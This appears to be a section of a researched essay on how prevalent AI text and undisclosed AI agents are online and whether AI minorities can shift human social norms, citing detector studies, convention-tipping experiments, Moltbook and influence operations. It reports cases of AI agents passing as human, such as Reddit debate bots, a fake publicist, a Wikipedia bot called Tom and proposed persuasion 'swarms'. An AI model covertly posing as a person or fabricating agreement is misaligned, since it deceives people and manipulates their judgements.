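The broadest measurement of AI text comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of the English-language web pages it sampled from July 2026. The team took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web, made between January 2021 and July 2026 by the non-profit archive Common Crawl. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that the company Pangram makes free to researchers. It uses statistical patterns in wording to score each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a significant sign of AI authorship.

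A threshold of 0.2 is low enough to include pages that a person drafted and a chatbot then reworked. The 10% is therefore the share of pages to which AI apparently contributed substantially, and the share that AI wrote alone must be smaller.

Many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so AI is unlikely to have written them. Among pages in the July 2026 snapshot dated after that release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. This figure better reflects what readers of new material encounter, but only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and they are not a random subset. Blog and news software often adds a date automatically, whereas a plumber's home page may well have none. The 35% figure is too high for new pages in general if sites that date their pages also use AI more than others do, and too low if undated spam sites use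 it most. Pew Research Center notes that Dolezal and colleagues, using a different archive and method, also found 35% for newly published websites, which makes a very large error less likely.

The detector makes mistakes as well. It flagged about 1% of pages even in 2021 and 2022, and nearly all of those must be false alarms. Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total is then

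$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

If *q* is 10% and *f* is 1%, the true share is 9.1% for a detector that catches every AI page, 10.1% for one that catches 90% of them, and 13% for one that catches 70%. The headline figure is fairly robust to false alarms, but the larger risk is that the detector misses many AI pages.

In samples from early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages. False alarms matter much more for the low figures. The .gov figure comes from about five pages out of 669, and some or all of those may have been flagged by mistake. AI text is thus fairly common on commercial sites, but there is hardly any sign of it on the sites of American universities and government bodies. Official sites may keep more old pages online, which could explain part of the gap.

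The totals are also more reliable than the classifications of single pages. Pew ran 62,370 of the pages through a second detector, Pangram's commercial one, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But most pages show no sign of AI, so two detectors flagging pages at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 90%. If the two detectors flagged similar numbers of pages, these figures imply that they agreed on only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. Both detectors also come from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes.

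Counting only articles gives a higher share. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* averaged the verdicts of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl. Mostly AI-generated articles rose to 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and to 48% within two years. The share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* presents this as a sign that the feared takeover of online writing has not happened so far.

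Graphite, a marketing agency, suspects that the growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search results. That explanation suits its business, which is helping companies attract readers. Graphite has released the detectors' results but not the addresses of the articles, so outsiders can recompute the averages but can't recheck the texts. The growth may also only appear to have stopped because a growing share of AI writing escapes detection. The three detectors missed under 2% of test articles on average, but the agency had generated those articles itself and did not test AI drafts that a person had edited.

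### Text in people's feeds

Common Crawl largely misses pages behind a login, including much of social media, where an agent would mostly meet people. The best figures for those sites come from companies that sell AI detectors. One of them, GPTZero, offers a browser extension that labels posts as its users scroll. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that the extension flagged 18% of the posts it scanned on five platforms between July and October 2026. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. The 18% average depends heavily on which sites these users visit, so the figures for single platforms are more useful.

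Pangram collected about a million posts in a similar way from users who agreed to share their data. It classed 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated, against 13% on Reddit, where 98% of replies were human-written, The Decoder reports. The two companies' figures for LinkedIn are close, although they measure slightly different things. People who install a detector are not typical readers. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues that his figures are therefore a lower bound, because such people are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested several detectors independently and found error rates near zero for Pangram's commercial product, while open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text. This is some reason to trust vendors' figures, though the test covered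 genres such as news, novels and restaurant reviews, not LinkedIn posts.

LinkedIn, where people generally post under their own names and next to their employment history, has the most AI text of any platform in both datasets. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* quotes Pangram's conclusion that people readily let AI speak for them in professional settings "associated with their real identity", and do so less on casual and anonymous platforms. Presumably a person chose to post much of this text, so it is weak evidence that artificial agents are numerous. But it does make any existing agents harder to spot, because their posts will hardly stand out among those of so many real professionals who use AI, and readers who recognise AI prose can no longer infer that there is no person behind the account.

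### Automated accounts

Meta regularly publishes an estimate of how common fake accounts are on Facebook. Its *Report March 2026* (2026) put them at about 4% of the people active on Facebook each day in the third quarter of 2025, and 5% in the fourth. Meta has told investors that it bases such estimates on its own review of a limited sample of accounts and on considerable judgement.

However, people run some fake accounts themselves. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes personal profiles made for businesses or pets in its definition of fake accounts, and a scammer who types every message himself would also count. Reviewers can also count only the fakes they notice. An agent that passes well as human is less likely to appear in the estimate, so the 5% can't serve even as an upper limit on undisclosed agents.

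Removals are still harder to interpret. Meta took action against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. That is an increase of nearly 60%, during a period in which the estimated share rose by one percentage point. The company often catches such accounts within minutes of their creation, before they can have met many people. The same caution applies to other platforms' announcements:

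- Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet*.
- X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in July 2026, as reported in The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).
- LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, a company representative told users in a post that Fortune (2026) covered.

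These numbers measure how hard people are trying to get bots onto the platforms and how hard the platforms are trying to keep them out, but not how many bots remain.

Academic researchers usually estimate how common bots are by running a detection program over the accounts that took part in a discussion. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng, 2025) describes the largest recent attempt, in which Ng and Kathleen Carley analysed over 200 million users who had discussed seven global events and found that about 20% were bots. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still cites an older estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. In a sample of tweets about activism, *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* classed 44,121 of 93,499 accounts as bots, nearly half.

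Much of this spread probably comes from the choice of sample. Contested events attract people who want to amplify a message, so the accounts discussing them will include more bots than a platform as a whole. The estimates also depend on the cutoff researchers choose. Botometer, a widely used detector and one of two methods in the activism study, scores how likely an account is to be partly or fully automated, and researchers have to decide how high a score counts as a bot. The activism study's figures of 20% and 48% are not estimates for everyone on social media, and many of the accounts behind them do little more than retweet.

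Better estimates would need access that only the platforms have. In *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty*, Moore (2023) concluded that the public and investors should not have to rely on the companies' own figures and called for regular, independent audits.

The number of bots that people recognise on Reddit appears to be declining. For *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,389 accounts that users had identified as bots by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". The number of active ones peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and has fallen since early 2022, before Reddit began charging developers for access to its data in 2023. The researchers admit that they undercount covert bots, which often disappear before collecting the ten votes needed for inclusion. According to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026), language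 models have brought the cost of a convincing bot account close to zero, which is a reason to expect more covert bots. Covert bots could therefore be multiplying while recognised ones decline, and Sun's data would not show it.

### Agents with a lasting role

Nobody appears to have counted the artificial agents that hold a continuing place among people, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

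| Agent | Role | Do its contacts know it is artificial? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoModerator | Moderator on Reddit | Yes | Reddit, with settings chosen by each forum's moderators |
| The AI "teammate" that Terry studied | Colleague in several teams | Yes | The company that deployed it |
| Kyle | Chief executive of HurumoAI | Most of them | Evan Ratliff, the founder |
| The Zurich bots | Debaters on r/changemyview | Not during the experiment | University researchers |
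| "June Barton" | Publicist who writes to journalists | Not from her e-mails | Movchan Agency, a public relations firm |

AutoModerator has been active by far the longest. The community developed it, and Reddit adopted it as an official tool around 2015. Sun and colleagues count more than 600 million comments from it since then, and it is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in their data combined. Moderators rely on it for the routine governance of their forums, which gives it some authority. Yet it has none of the qualities that worry Dennett or Seth. It applies settings that humans choose, its name shows that it is automated, and it does not befriend users. A few openly artificial accounts have had a more sociable role, such as VisualMod, an AI-powered community character that became popular on Reddit in 2023.

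June Barton, a fake publicist, shows how hard it can be to classify an undisclosed case. In July 2026 Barton e-mailed the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré to suggest a story about a wellness app, and wrote again after getting no reply. In *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (2026), Harrison Dupré describes enlarging Barton's photograph and finding the watermark of a website that generates faces. The address of Barton's supposed employer redirected to Movchan Agency, a firm based in the United Kingdom that was using a roster of such characters. The app's founder confirmed that the agency worked for him but told her he had not known about the practice. The face was certainly artificial, but the e-mails may have come from a language model or from a person at the agency. If a person wrote them, Barton was a false identity for a human worker, not an artificial agent.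 Political campaigns use similar characters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes fake political scientists in an Iranian operation that the company removed before it had built a real audience.

Companies mostly disclose their AI agents, at least to staff. Sandle (2026), in *When AI becomes 'Sally from accounts'*, warns that a name, a job title and a personality could make such agents dangerously easy to trust. An outside customer or supplier who gets an e-mail from "Sally" may not know it came from an AI agent unless the company tells them.

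A person or an organisation controls every agent in the table, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how many independent interests have entered social life. On premise 2, the cases show that artificial agents can occupy real positions, and at least one has done so for over a decade, but they don't show that such agents are already numerous. The agent that is clearly best placed is also the least like a person.

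### How prevalence affects trust

If undisclosed agents did become common, even people whose judgement was as good as before would make more mistakes in trusting others. Suppose that callers on video are either humans or AIs, and that people take 48% of the AIs for human, as they did with Tavus' avatar Griffin. Suppose also that they take 80% of real humans for human. This second figure is an assumption, because Tavus reported no comparison with real callers. If a share *p* of all callers are AIs, the share of AIs among the callers whom people take for human is

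$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{taken for human}) = \frac{0.48\,p}{0.48\,p + 0.80\,(1 - p)}$$

If 100 of 1,000 callers are AIs, people accept 48 AIs and 720 humans, so AIs make up about 6% of the callers they accept. If 500 of the callers are AIs, people accept 240 AIs and 400 humans, and the share rises to 37.5%, even though each AI is no more likely to be accepted than before.

| AIs among all callers | AIs among those taken for human | Humans among those taken for AI |
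|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 97% |
| 10% | 6% | 78% |
| 25% | 17% | 54% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 28% |

These results don't depend heavily on the assumption that people recognise 80% of real humans as human. If people recognised 95%, AIs would make up 5% of the callers accepted as human when a tenth of all callers are AIs, and 34% when half are. If people recognised only 67%, as Jones and Bergen's judges did in typed conversations, the shares would be 7% and 42%.

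This formula needs the share of encounters that are with AIs, which can differ from the share of accounts that are AIs. If 1% of callers were AIs but each made 50 times as many calls as a human, AIs would make about a third of all calls. LinkedIn's 42% would be the wrong number to use because it is a share of posts, and most of the people behind those posts may be real.

When AIs are rare, most callers suspected of being machines are human. If 10% of callers are AIs, 78% of these suspicions are wrong. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* describes "you're a bot" as a common accusation in online arguments. On these assumptions, the accusation would usually be false until AIs made up more than a quarter of callers.

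People would presumably become warier as AIs spread, but general wariness doesn't help much. Suppose half of all callers are AIs, and people accept 80% of the humans and 48% of the AIs. If people grow more suspicious and accept only 60% of the humans and 36% of the AIs, AIs still make up 37.5% of accepted callers, because both rates have fallen by the same proportion. People also now turn away 40% of the humans instead of 20%.

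## Can a minority of artificial members change a group's norms?

People learn what is normal largely by watching those around them. If enough of those around them online are machines, that sense of what is normal could shift without anyone arguing for the change. This is one way premise 3 could come true, and researchers have tested parts of this process in the laboratory.

A social convention is a way of doing things that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Driving on the left is sensible in Britain only because everybody else there does it. Anyone who breaks a convention alone is usually worse off, which keeps people following it even when nobody likes it. But once a person meets an alternative often enough, she is better off switching, and her switch makes the alternative more common for everyone else. The tipping point is the share of committed dissenters above which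 this process leads the whole group to switch.

### Ten groups and a photograph

Earlier estimates of the tipping point ranged from 10% of a group, in computer simulations of language, to nearly 40%, in observational work on gender conventions in corporate leadership. These estimates are hard to improve by observation because nobody can vary the size of a minority in a real society. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) therefore built small artificial societies in which they could control the minority's size, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*.

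In one experiment, 194 people recruited online played a naming game in ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face and had to give it a name. The software paired members at random, and both typed a name at the same time. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They then saw what their partner had typed and moved to a new partner. Nobody earned anything for agreement across the group, but every group soon settled on one name.

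At that point a few confederates of the researchers began entering a different name and kept to it whatever anyone else did. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the members, and they failed, with an average of only 6% of the ordinary members using the new name at the end. In the other five groups they made up 25% to 31%, and most of the ordinary members switched. In one case, the difference between failure and success was a single extra confederate.

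The experiment had only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21% and 25%, so it can't show exactly where the threshold lies. The result is more convincing than the small sample suggests because the researchers had predicted it. From an earlier experiment, they estimated that people choose a name based on about their last 12 exchanges, and simulations with that memory gave a tipping point of 24.2%. They warn that 25% is not a universal value. Their participants had no attachment to any name and were paid to match, so these conventions were about as easy to change as any could be.

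The confederates resembled undisclosed AI agents in that the other members could not tell them apart from anyone else. They only repeated one word, which even the simplest bot could do.

### A worked example

Suppose a person remembers her last 12 exchanges and switches when 7 or more of them show the new convention. If a share *q* of all exchanges show it, and her 12 are a random sample, the chance that she chooses it at a given decision is

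$$s(q) = \sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k} q^k (1-q)^{12-k}$$

The chance of switching is about 0.07% when 15% of exchanges show the new convention, 1.4% at 25% and 8.5% at 35%. From 15% to 35%, exposure slightly more than doubles, while the chance of switching rises more than a hundredfold.

People who switch then add to everybody else's exposure. If a share *c* of the group is committed to the new convention, the next level of exposure is

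$$q_{\text{next}} = c + (1-c)\,s(q)$$

When 25% of the group is committed to the new convention, the first converts raise exposure to it by about one percentage point, and exposure levels off between 26% and 27%. When 35% is committed, 8.5% of the other members' choices go to the new convention, which raises exposure to 40.5%. The other members' chance of switching is then 17%, and the old convention collapses.

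The tipping point is about 29% under this rule, which assumes that someone whose memory is split 6–6 stays with the old convention. If they toss a coin instead, the tipping point falls to 24.2%, the same figure that Centola and colleagues obtained from their simulations.

As with the video callers earlier, what counts is the share of exchanges, not the share of members. If 5% of accounts post six times as often as the rest, they supply

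$$\frac{0.05 \times 6}{0.05 \times 6 + 0.95} = \frac{0.30}{1.25} = 24\%$$

of what people see. One account in twenty could thus bring a group to the edge of tipping. Meta's estimate of fake accounts on Facebook is also about 5%, but those accounts serve many different purposes, and the calculation requires every one of them to push the same alternative all the time.

In the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues used simulations to test how the tipping threshold changes under different assumptions. When people remembered 100 exchanges, the threshold rose to 40%. When they liked the new convention twice as much as the old one, it fell below 10%. When each person dealt with only a few neighbours, it dropped slightly but stayed above 20%. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models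 of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues have since shown in experiments that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point. That is encouraging for the theory, but it also means that the 25% threshold can't be assumed to apply to a forum or a workplace without measuring.

The example has other omissions that are harder to repair. It counts everyone's behaviour equally, whereas people pay more attention to friends, experts and those they trust. Real people can also ask for reasons, or leave. And a group can throw dissenters out, as Wikipedia did with an AI agent called Tom. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) recounts that editors began asking on Tom's talk page whether a human was behind it. Tom conceded that it was a bot and argued that the site's policy against bots was misguided, but it remained blocked.

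### Language models among themselves

Centola's co-author Andrea Baronchelli later helped run a similar game without humans. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) created populations of 24 agents, all copies of the same language model. In each exchange, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five exchanges, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a population.

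The researchers tested three of Meta's Llama models and one of Anthropic's Claude models. All four converged on a single letter, three of them within 15 rounds. Larger populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The populations favoured certain letters even when single agents did not. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time at their first exchange. This is statistically no different from chance, so a developer who tested one agent for bias would have found none. By the third exchange, agents in typical situations chose M 56.3% of the time, because they reacted differently to the same history of successes and failures depending on which letter had succeeded. Repeated interaction then amplified the difference until M usually took over.

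Ashery and colleagues also added committed minorities. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and on which convention was in place. With Llama 3.1, a population that started on the weaker letter abandoned it even without dissenters. The human figure of 25% is therefore no guide to how AI populations behave.

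Critics objected that such results cannot be told apart from data leakage, since the models may be reproducing patterns in their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that this explanation overlooks the collective dynamics, including biases that appear only in groups. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, who used simulated agents based on probabilities extracted from four models. The collective preference grew stronger as populations grew, until beyond a certain size every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. A convention is supposed to be arbitrary, but a large population of identical agents may not be equally likely to settle on a different one.

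For human society, the preference shared by AI systems matters more than the tipping points. Many copies of one model may favour the same norm without anyone coordinating them, whereas a human minority has to organise before it can push in one direction.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in early 2026, offers a richer example of culture than the letters used in laboratory experiments. It looks much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and hundreds of sub-communities, and most of its users are supposed to be AI agents.

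Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, collected 202,213 posts by 3,479 authors over 15 days in April and May 2026. They asked whether news about AI, such as a court ruling or a security breach, led agents to make claims about agents as a group, for instance about their rights or the threats they face. At first sight it did, since 11.9% of posts about legal matters contained such claims, compared with about 3% of posts not tied to an event.

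But only 26 of the 227 accounts in the analysis made any strong claim of this kind, and two of them produced 44% of the total. A single account wrote 46% of the claims about legal matters. Once Cha and Kim adjusted for such differences between accounts, the effect of legal news was no longer statistically significant. Most of what looked like a community developing a group identity came from a handful of accounts, whose owners may have written prompts that encouraged it.

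Posting in general was also lopsided, with the most active tenth of authors writing 78.1% of the posts and the busiest account averaging one every 3.4 minutes. Human forums also depend heavily on a few prolific members, so this alone doesn't show that Moltbook lacks a real social structure. The claims are uncertain because a language model identified them, and when a second model checked a sample, it confirmed only 38% of the claims the first had found. Cha and Kim also couldn't verify that every account belonged to an agent.

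Lewis, a philosopher, studied the network's first twelve days and selected three agents whose activity patterns ruled out a human typing for them. She found that they put human traditions to practical use. Islamic scholars authenticate sayings of the Prophet through chains of named transmitters, and agents borrowed this idea as a way to check whether a piece of software or a stored memory could be trusted. They used the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced, to describe how an agent persists from one session to the next. These uses were inventive, but the ideas came from humans, and three selected cases can't show how widespread the practice was.

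This evidence suggests that agents can produce the outward forms of a community. We do not yet know whether they form lasting relationships and norms that would survive a change in their prompts.

### Mixed groups

The experiments most relevant to premise 3 put humans and AI agents in the same group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied mixed groups of 24. Everyone described the same tangram, an ambiguous figure made of simple geometric shapes, over 40 rounds. After each round, participants saw a randomly assigned partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. Nobody was told who was human. The agents ran on a Qwen model from Alibaba, and in the main experiment they were not instructed to promote anything.

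The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity of the final descriptions, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement.

| Share of AI agents | Final agreement | Who moved more towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents, though not by a statistically significant margin |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | Humans |
| 50% | 0.59 | Humans |
| 75% | 0.73 | Humans |

A few agents apparently helped the humans agree, while larger numbers made agreement harder. When agents made up three quarters of the group, agreement returned, but with the agents' style of description. The group with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with many settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The average score for how far a description compared the figure to something in the real world fell from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

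The agents had no cause to promote, but they had the influence of a committed minority because, as copies of one model, they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than the humans did. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, agreement in the group fell by a further 9.6%, and the ratio of the agents' influence on the group's underlying ideas to their influence on its vocabulary more than doubled. With a smaller and less consistent model, the humans mostly agreed among themselves again.

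The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on these percentages. The condition with 12.5% agents had only three agents, and the one with 75% had only six humans, so each seems to have used a single group. Conventions depend on chance events early on. A group might think of "rabbit" in the third round or never find a good comparison, whatever its share of agents. The dip at 33.3% and 50% could partly be due to chance.

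The difference in content is better supported, because another experiment also found it. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe tangrams to each other so the partner could pick the right one from a grid. In human pairs, 68% of the descriptions were comparisons, such as "the ice skater", against 5% in pairs of AIs running on OpenAI's GPT-5. Human pairs improved from 81% correct to 93% over five blocks and shortened their messages from 20 words to 6. AI pairs reached 99% but still wrote 56 words per message. Mixed pairs improved only from 54% to about 70%.

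Jones and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to write short, humanlike comparisons. Its human partners took it for a person 59% of the time, up from 12%. Yet the mixed pairs were still less accurate than all-human pairs and reused less of each other's wording, so an agent can pass as human and still be poor at joining a human convention. An agent that passes can get into a group more easily, but it seems to also need numbers or persistence to influence the group's habits.

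### When people know

Chen and colleagues asked participants afterwards which partners they had taken for AI. People were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description from a supposed AI. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 75% agents, even though people there agreed less with the final description than people in the group with few agents did. The researchers conclude that hiding an agent's identity removes a protective reaction. That may be right, but people may instead have guessed "AI" because they found a description stiff and didn't want to copy it.

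Other experiments suggest that disclosure does not always reduce influence. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), researchers added a bot with accurate views to networks of people who could choose whom to follow. People moved towards the bot's views and began to follow other humans who shared those views, although 51% reported having dealt with a bot, as did 22% of people in networks without one. The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) joined ten-minute discussions among four or five people and raised arguments that nobody had mentioned. It widened the range of the discussion even when participants knew it was AI. Both bots offered something useful, and that may matter more to people than where it comes from.

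Much simpler programs can also change how a group behaves. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, reviewed studies from several fields and found effects in both directions:

- In a coordination puzzle, bots that occasionally acted at random helped people to escape from bad solutions and finish sooner, even when the people knew they were dealing with bots.
- Bots trained to imitate human behaviour adapted too slowly in a group-formation game, and mixed groups did worse than all-human or all-bot ones.
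- A few undercover bots that always cooperated made people more cooperative in some experiments. They failed to in others, and so did bots that people could identify.
- In online auctions, programs that bid at the last moment put off first-time bidders, who became less likely to return.

The auction case shows how a norm can change by selection. When some bidders leave, typical behaviour in the auction can change even if the remaining bidders act as they did before.

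Tsvetkova and colleagues also point out that machines can affect a group without taking part in a given exchange, because people treat each other differently when they suspect that some members are machines. People cooperate less when they know they are dealing with bots. If they start to suspect everyone, they would presumably cooperate less with other humans too.

### Fabricated agreement

Someone who controls many agents could try to exploit all this. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of "swarms" of AI personas that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal and, with little supervision, adapt to the people they meet. Older botnets repeated the same message, which made them fairly easy to spot. Personas that differ in tone and background could look like many unconnected people who happen to agree.

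Agreement among several people is persuasive because independent opinions are good evidence. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely to begin with. If five people reach the same answer independently, the odds that they are right are about 7.6 to 1. If one operator runs all five accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, the same as for one person. People who believe the five accounts are independent will be far more confident than they should be, and may repeat the claim to others who then count them as a sixth independent source.

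Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are conditional and that platform design and public scepticism could limit them. They also report evidence against their concern. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign may also have aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that constrained human operators. AI can produce more posts, but the 2016 posts reached a narrow audience, and more posts would not necessarily reach a wider one.

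Recent campaigns have used AI in less futuristic ways. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had stopped one operation from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators had set up a research centre in Latin America and controlled it through an invented person. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the local staff apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for, and wrote much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that they also had ChatGPT write updates for their bosses.

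The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation used seven fake journalists, who placed nearly 100 articles. The operation also posted AI-written comments in bulk on social media. Those comments come closest to the mechanism in the tipping experiments, because they used many artificial voices to try to shift what looks normal, but they attracted little attention. The operators had more success when they borrowed the credibility of institutions people already trusted, such as newspapers and research centres. An official denial proves that a claim reached somebody important, but it doesn't show how many people believed it.

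People ran both operations, so neither was a swarm in Schroeder's sense. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale, and they expect combinations of humans and AI to come first. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) leaves open whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion.

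However, the known cases may not be typical, because OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects among its own users. Operators who run a freely available model on their own computers would not appear in its records.

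## How AI changes the way people speak, write and behave

Influence campaigns work only while the people behind them stay hidden. AI can also bring about premise 3 openly, because people pick up habits from AI systems they knowingly use every day. Some of those habits end up in the text companies use to train later systems. This applies fully to disclosed agents, and also to simple chatbots that aren't agents.

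### From human text to human habit and back

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, gave this idea its name. By machine culture they mean culture that machines generate or mediate. Researchers who study cultural evolution explain it by variation, transmission and selection, much as biologists explain the evolution of species. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines now take part in all three, since they create new ideas, pass on old ones in conversation and choose what appears in people's feeds. They also expected companies to train future models on a mixture of human and machine content. That closes a loop:

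1. People write text, which carries their habits of wording and argument.
2. A company trains a model on the text and then adjusts the model's behaviour, which makes some words far more common in its answers than in human writing.
3. The model answers millions of people, and all of them get answers with the same skewed preferences.
4. Some of these people start using its words or arguments when they speak and write unaided.
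5. What they write becomes training material for the next model.

Steps 1 to 4 can change a society even if nobody ever trains another model, because people also learn from each other. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, make this point, and add that producing text is not enough. Somebody has to adopt the wording, and it has to last. They argue that even a small influence can then accumulate. Suppose that a share *u* of what circulates each year comes from a model that uses a certain phrase at rate *m*, while everything else repeats last year's rate *x*:

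$$x_{t+1} = (1-u)\,x_t + u\,m$$

If *u* is 5%, the gap between the phrase's rate of use and the model's rate shrinks by 5% each year. The change in any single year is small, but after 14 years the gap has shrunk by just over half.

This assumes that nothing pulls people back to their old usage. If older books, relatives and teachers also pull the phrase 15% of the way back towards its original rate each year, its rate settles only a quarter of the way from the original to the model's. The model's rate can change too, as it did in the best-known example.

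### ChatGPT's words in speech

Speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, because an essay full of them may only show that its author used ChatGPT. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that these words became more common in 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences as well as in written abstracts. But conference speakers often prepare what they say, sometimes with a chatbot.

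Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore turned to podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and a 2026 revision greatly enlarged their data. To find out which words ChatGPT prefers, they had OpenAI's models edit abstracts, e-mails, student essays and other human texts, and compared the wording before and after. "Delve" was at or near the top, and "showcase", "boast", "intricacies" and "meticulous" also scored highly. The team then gathered 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. After they removed monologues and used an audio classifier to filter out scripted dialogue, 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) remained.

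Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so comparing speech before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would prove little. For each word they studied, Yakura and colleagues therefore built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT does not particularly favour. They chose the mix to closely match the word's popularity before the release. The mix's popularity afterwards is an estimate of how popular the word would have been without ChatGPT.

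Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% above this estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The increase was 32% in education podcasts, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and 31% in business podcasts. It was only 9% across a general sample of podcasts, and in sports podcasts the share was 7% below the estimate. The change was concentrated among people who talk about technology, learning and business, who presumably encountered ChatGPT's writing earliest.

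Other words besides "delve" also became more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls and 8 became less common, though the change was clear for only 13 of the increases and 2 of the decreases. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched in other months. For 28 dates whose comparison periods ended before the real launch, these words showed no change on average. This makes it hard to argue that ChatGPT merely amplified words that were already spreading.

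Usage of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology and 35% below it in the general sample. By then the press and social media had made the word notorious, and OpenAI's newer models used it less than people do. Speakers may have been avoiding a word that sounded like a chatbot, or imitating the newer models. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, stayed above their estimates. If speakers were avoiding "delve", then people can break the loop, but only for habits they have noticed.

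An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that people pick up words directly from chatbots. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

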